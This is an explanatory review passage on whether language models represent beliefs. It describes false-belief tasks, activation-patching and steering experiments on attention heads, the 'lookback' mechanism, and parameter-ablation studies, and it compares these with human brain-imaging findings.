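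Brain-imaging researchers use the same comparison with adults. In a story from *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, John tells Emily that he has a Porsche, but his car is a Ford, and Emily knows too little about cars to notice. People in the scanner have to say what she thinks the car is. In the control story, somebody photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is being developed. Several brain regions are more active during the belief stories, including the temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the ear, and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, as *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* reports. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that some brain regions are specialised for thinking about minds.

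Leekam's *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (2016) reviews an objection to this control. A "false" photograph accurately shows an earlier scene, while a false belief misrepresents the present. A closer match to a false belief is a signpost that still points to the playground after the ice cream van has moved to the church. Children's scores on sign tasks correlate strongly with their false-belief scores, even after researchers allow for age and photograph scores. In one study that used hardly any language, autistic children failed both the sign task and the belief task, so their difficulty may be with misrepresentation in general. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that the right temporoparietal junction also responds more to false beliefs than to false signs, though they note that some researchers disagree.

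### A food truck and a Python list

Sahin and colleagues used tasks about beliefs, photographs and computer code. In one of their three belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the true-belief version, she watches him move it. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before or after the move, and the model has to say where the picture shows it.

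The Python code creates a list called a, creates b from it, and then changes an item in a. The model has to predict what b contains at that position.

- **b = a.copy()** makes a separate list, so b keeps the old item, like a false belief or an outdated photograph.
- **b = a** makes b another name (an alias) for the same list, so b has the new item, like a belief that has kept up with events.

A change in what Alice saw normally changes the right answer too, so a head that affects the answer might carry either piece of information. The researchers separated them with pairs of prompts like this one:

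| | Truck starts on | Bob moves it to | Alice sees the move | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | No | Elm Avenue |
| Target | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue | Yes | Elm Avenue |

They copied one head's output from the source into the target. If the head carries the answer, the model's output should not change, because both answers are Elm Avenue. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift towards the target's old location, Juniper Lane. In other pairs, the answers differed but Alice's belief was out of date in both prompts or in neither, so copying a head that carries the answer should change the output.

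The heads that signalled a mismatch between a representation and the world were mostly in layers 29–35, while those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36–46. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects in the two comparisons correlated at only about 0.2, so these were largely different heads.

A third kind of pair changed both the divergence and the answer. If the effects of these two changes add up, each head's effect here should roughly equal the sum of its effects in the other two comparisons. The sums correlated with the actual effects at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. The result was almost the same in a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

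To compare tasks, the researchers correlated the heads' effects in one task with their effects in another, counting negative effects as zero.

| Tasks compared | Heads signalling divergence | Heads retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.757 | 0.974 |
| Belief and code | 0.902 | 0.734 |
| Photograph and code | 0.848 | 0.731 |

The high correlation between belief and code is the most surprising figure, because a Python list has no characters, places or plot. If a model had only learned how stories like Sally and Anne's usually end, there would be no reason to expect it to use the same heads for both. The retrieval heads also seem to have a very general function. Their effects on belief answers correlated at 0.923 with their effects in a story that had no believer or photograph, where the question was simply where the truck was.

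### Directions taken from photographs

High correlations show that the same heads matter across tasks, but those heads could still carry different information in each one. Sahin and colleagues tested this by steering 22 of the divergence heads in Qwen. They calculated a direction for each head from one task and added it while the model processed another.

The effect is measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the log odds that testers use to score Sean's story. Directions from belief prompts moved belief answers 20.9 logits further towards the wrong location than a random push of the same size did, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than a billion. Directions from photograph prompts moved them by 23.2, and directions from code by 15.6. The next table gives each effect as a share of the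 effect of the task's own directions.

| Prompts steered | Directions from belief | Directions from photographs | Directions from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The top row is strong evidence of a shared signal. The photograph directions did slightly better than the belief directions, even though the researchers calculated and tested the belief directions on the same prompts, which gave those directions an advantage. The other rows show that the signal is only partly shared. Some of the unevenness may arise because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their effects on belief stories.

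The divergence signal may work by changing where the retrieval heads get their information. When Alice had missed the move, 26 retrieval heads in the last layers gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting a false-belief direction just before these layers made the heads attend more to the current location than the old one. But the model's accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random direction. Adding the direction to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, a larger drop than any control direction caused. Sahin and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

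### The old place or the first place

In all the test stories, the old location is also the first one mentioned. A signal that seems to mean "this belief is out of date" could therefore mean "use the first place named".

In one check using code, the divergence heads produced similar outputs for programs that were alike in using a copy or an alias (a correlation of 0.85), while the item's position in the list mattered much less (0.10 to 0.21). In a harder check with several ways of writing a copy, the correlation with copying fell to 0.29, below the 0.41 for position. The researchers then built pairs of programs with the correct item at exactly the same point in both, and patching the heads still had roughly 90% or more of its usual effect.

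These checks make a simple position rule unlikely, but they don't completely separate a value's being old from its appearing earlier in the text. A program has to list the original item before it can replace it, so the old value still came before the new one. The stories could avoid this problem by varying the order of mention, as Trott and colleagues did when they sometimes had Anna move the book "to the basket from the box".

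### How a model finds Carla's drink

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the steps a model takes from a story to an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes her container holds.

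The main experiments used 80 stories that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly. The model seems to label characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so that Carla is the second character and coffee the second drink. It then answers in two stages:

1. It uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label of the matching drink, "second".
2. It uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

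Prakash and colleagues call each stage a lookback. The model stores a label beside a piece of information and puts a copy of the label where it will use the information later. An attention head then matches the two labels and retrieves the information.

To test this, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. If those activations already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contained only the label "first", it should output the first drink in the original story, "beer". Copying after layer 56 produced "tea", and copying between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer". Since "beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, that result is very hard to explain unless the model uses something like a label.

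Some prompts also state whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer to a question about what he believes her container holds is "unknown". Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed "unknown" to the name of a drink, but only in layers 10–23. Patching the question and answer tokens had this effect only after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both at once changed the answer, which makes sense if the model was matching a label in one place with its copy in the other.

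This is strong evidence that the model follows a systematic procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure is about beliefs, because a model would need the same two stages to answer "What is in Carla's container?" The steps that deal with who can see whom are closer to theory of mind. But the prompt states outright what each character can observe, and a character who misses something in these stories simply doesn't know about it, rather than holding a false belief. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism in stories from BigToM, the benchmark with Noor and her oat milk.

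### A few sensitive parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked at parameters instead of activations. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's errors on false-belief stories, and excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary web text. They then replaced the selected parameters, never more than 0.005% of any block, with an average value and tested the model on Kosinski's tasks and controls. Fourteen of the 15 models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

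The table shows five of the models before and after the change. The last column averages false-belief stories and controls.

| Model | False belief, unexpected contents | False belief, unexpected transfer | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 32% | 48% → 20% | 62% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% → 96% | 68% → 64% | 61% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 25% | 43% → 13% | 67% → 43% |
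| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 19% → 55% | 11% → 13% | 38% → 38% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74% → 73% | 61% → 63% | 62% → 63% |

Changing the same number of parameters at random had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried a range of set sizes for each model and reported the most damaging one, which tends to exaggerate the damage.

The damage also extended beyond beliefs. Llama 3 8B Instruct got better at questions about false beliefs about a container's contents, but its score fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked inside. It had apparently become more likely to answer with the contents named on the label, regardless of what the character knew. Most of the models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a general knowledge test.

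Wu and colleagues trace these effects to rotary position encoding, a common method of representing how far apart words are. Jamba doesn't use this method, and they found no set of parameters that significantly harmed its performance when changed. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology release that models use patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words "to form internal 'beliefs'". The results support the more modest conclusion that a model needs to keep track of word positions to follow a story. Losing that ability would lower its scores on a false-belief test, just as taking away people's reading glasses would lower theirs on a written one.

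### Where the studies agree

All three studies connect answers about beliefs to general-purpose parts of the model. Similarly, when Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units that respond to beliefs, the models also got worse at tracking objects.

Lookbacks and the divergence signal may be parts of the same process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects either an old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. Researchers could check this directly, because both teams studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

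Prakash and Sahin disagree about what the model's labels mean: Prakash holds that a label gives an item's place in the order of the story, while Sahin holds that the signal gives its role, as the old value or the current one. Prakash and colleagues also describe their mechanism as belief tracking, although they compared belief questions only with other belief questions. Without a task like the photograph one, they couldn't tell whether the mechanism also serves other purposes.

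Wu's results show that damaging rotary position encoding can disrupt a model's answers. But Jamba, which doesn't use that encoding, scored about as well as several of the other models. Rotary encoding therefore can't be essential to passing these tests, even if many models depend on it.

### Is general machinery enough?

Sahin and colleagues favour the view that the models track representations in general, whether the representation is a belief, a photograph or a copied list. This goes beyond the simplest cue integration, because Alice's truck and a Python program share no key verb or story pattern. But it falls short of a dedicated theory of mind. So far, no one has shown that the divergence signal marks whose belief is out of date, only that something is.

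A signal like that could explain a mistake described earlier. When Marta moved David's wine to the fridge, OLMo 2 13B tended to answer that Marta thought the wine was in the garage, and did so more often if David had missed the move. A model with one general "out of date" signal, not tied to David, would make this mistake. Nobody has tested whether OLMo 2 has one.

Another view is that theory of mind could require only general machinery. Attributing a belief to Sean means keeping an old state of the world separate from the current one, connecting the old one to Sean, and using it to predict what he will do. None of these steps requires parts used only for that purpose. Leekam similarly argues that children come to understand beliefs together with other representations, such as signs. The brain-imaging evidence suggests that adults do have specialised parts, but this counts against a model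 only under the computation-matching standard, and only if a match must include such parts.

This view seems reasonable­ only if the machinery connects each belief to the right person.

Prakash's results are some evidence that it can, since Llama's answers depended on which character the question named and on what that character could observe. The mistake about Marta is evidence that it doesn't always, at least in OLMo 2.

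Another possibility is that the models have computations specific to beliefs that nobody has found yet. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token of each prompt. In Prakash's stories, information about who could see whom first appeared much earlier, in the sentence that stated it. The step most like mindreading is working out from "she drives past" that Alice missed the move, which prompts about a photograph or a Python list don't require. This step may also happen before the last token, where Sahin's patching could not detect it.

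The head counts are also consistent with this. In Qwen, 49 heads had a significant effect on divergence in the belief stories and 19 did in the photograph stories, so at least 30 of the belief heads were not significant for photographs. Some of those may be specific to beliefs, although the threshold for significance was also higher for photographs. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who could read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations and change its performance by altering those activations.

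According to research that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the right temporoparietal junction in people reflects what somebody believes but not whether the belief is true. The divergence heads show the opposite pattern, since they respond to whether a representation is out of date and hardly at all to its content. But the researchers selected these heads for that response. A search for heads that carry the content of a belief, whether true or false, might find something more like the human pattern.

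### What would count as representing a belief

Sahin and colleagues tested models with 14 and 27 billion parameters, well below the current frontier. Prakash and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, but the largest was from 2024. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and patching the last token of a prompt would miss whatever they work out in that reasoning.

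Sahin's study also used a narrow set of materials, with three story templates and one code template, each containing one change and two possible answers. With only two places, a signal that points to the old place is hard to distinguish from a general bias against the current place. The researchers recommend adding a third place, or asking about two characters who remember different things. They did not test intentions, desires or beliefs about beliefs, and they say their results do not establish whether the models reason about minds at all.

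Testing more models on more stories would not by itself settle the disagreement, because a sceptic can describe almost any mechanism as general bookkeeping, and a supporter can reply that bookkeeping is how theory of mind works. Researchers therefore need to decide before an experiment what would count as representing a belief. Prakash and colleagues mention four criteria from earlier work: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Patching and steering mainly test use, meaning whether the model's answers depend on the representation.

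A stricter criterion could require the representation to be specific to one person. Changing the model's representation of Alice's belief should then change its predictions about where Alice will go and what she will tell a friend, but not its predictions about Bob, who moved the truck. Sahin and colleagues asked about only one character's belief in each story, so they have not tested whether their divergence signal meets this criterion.
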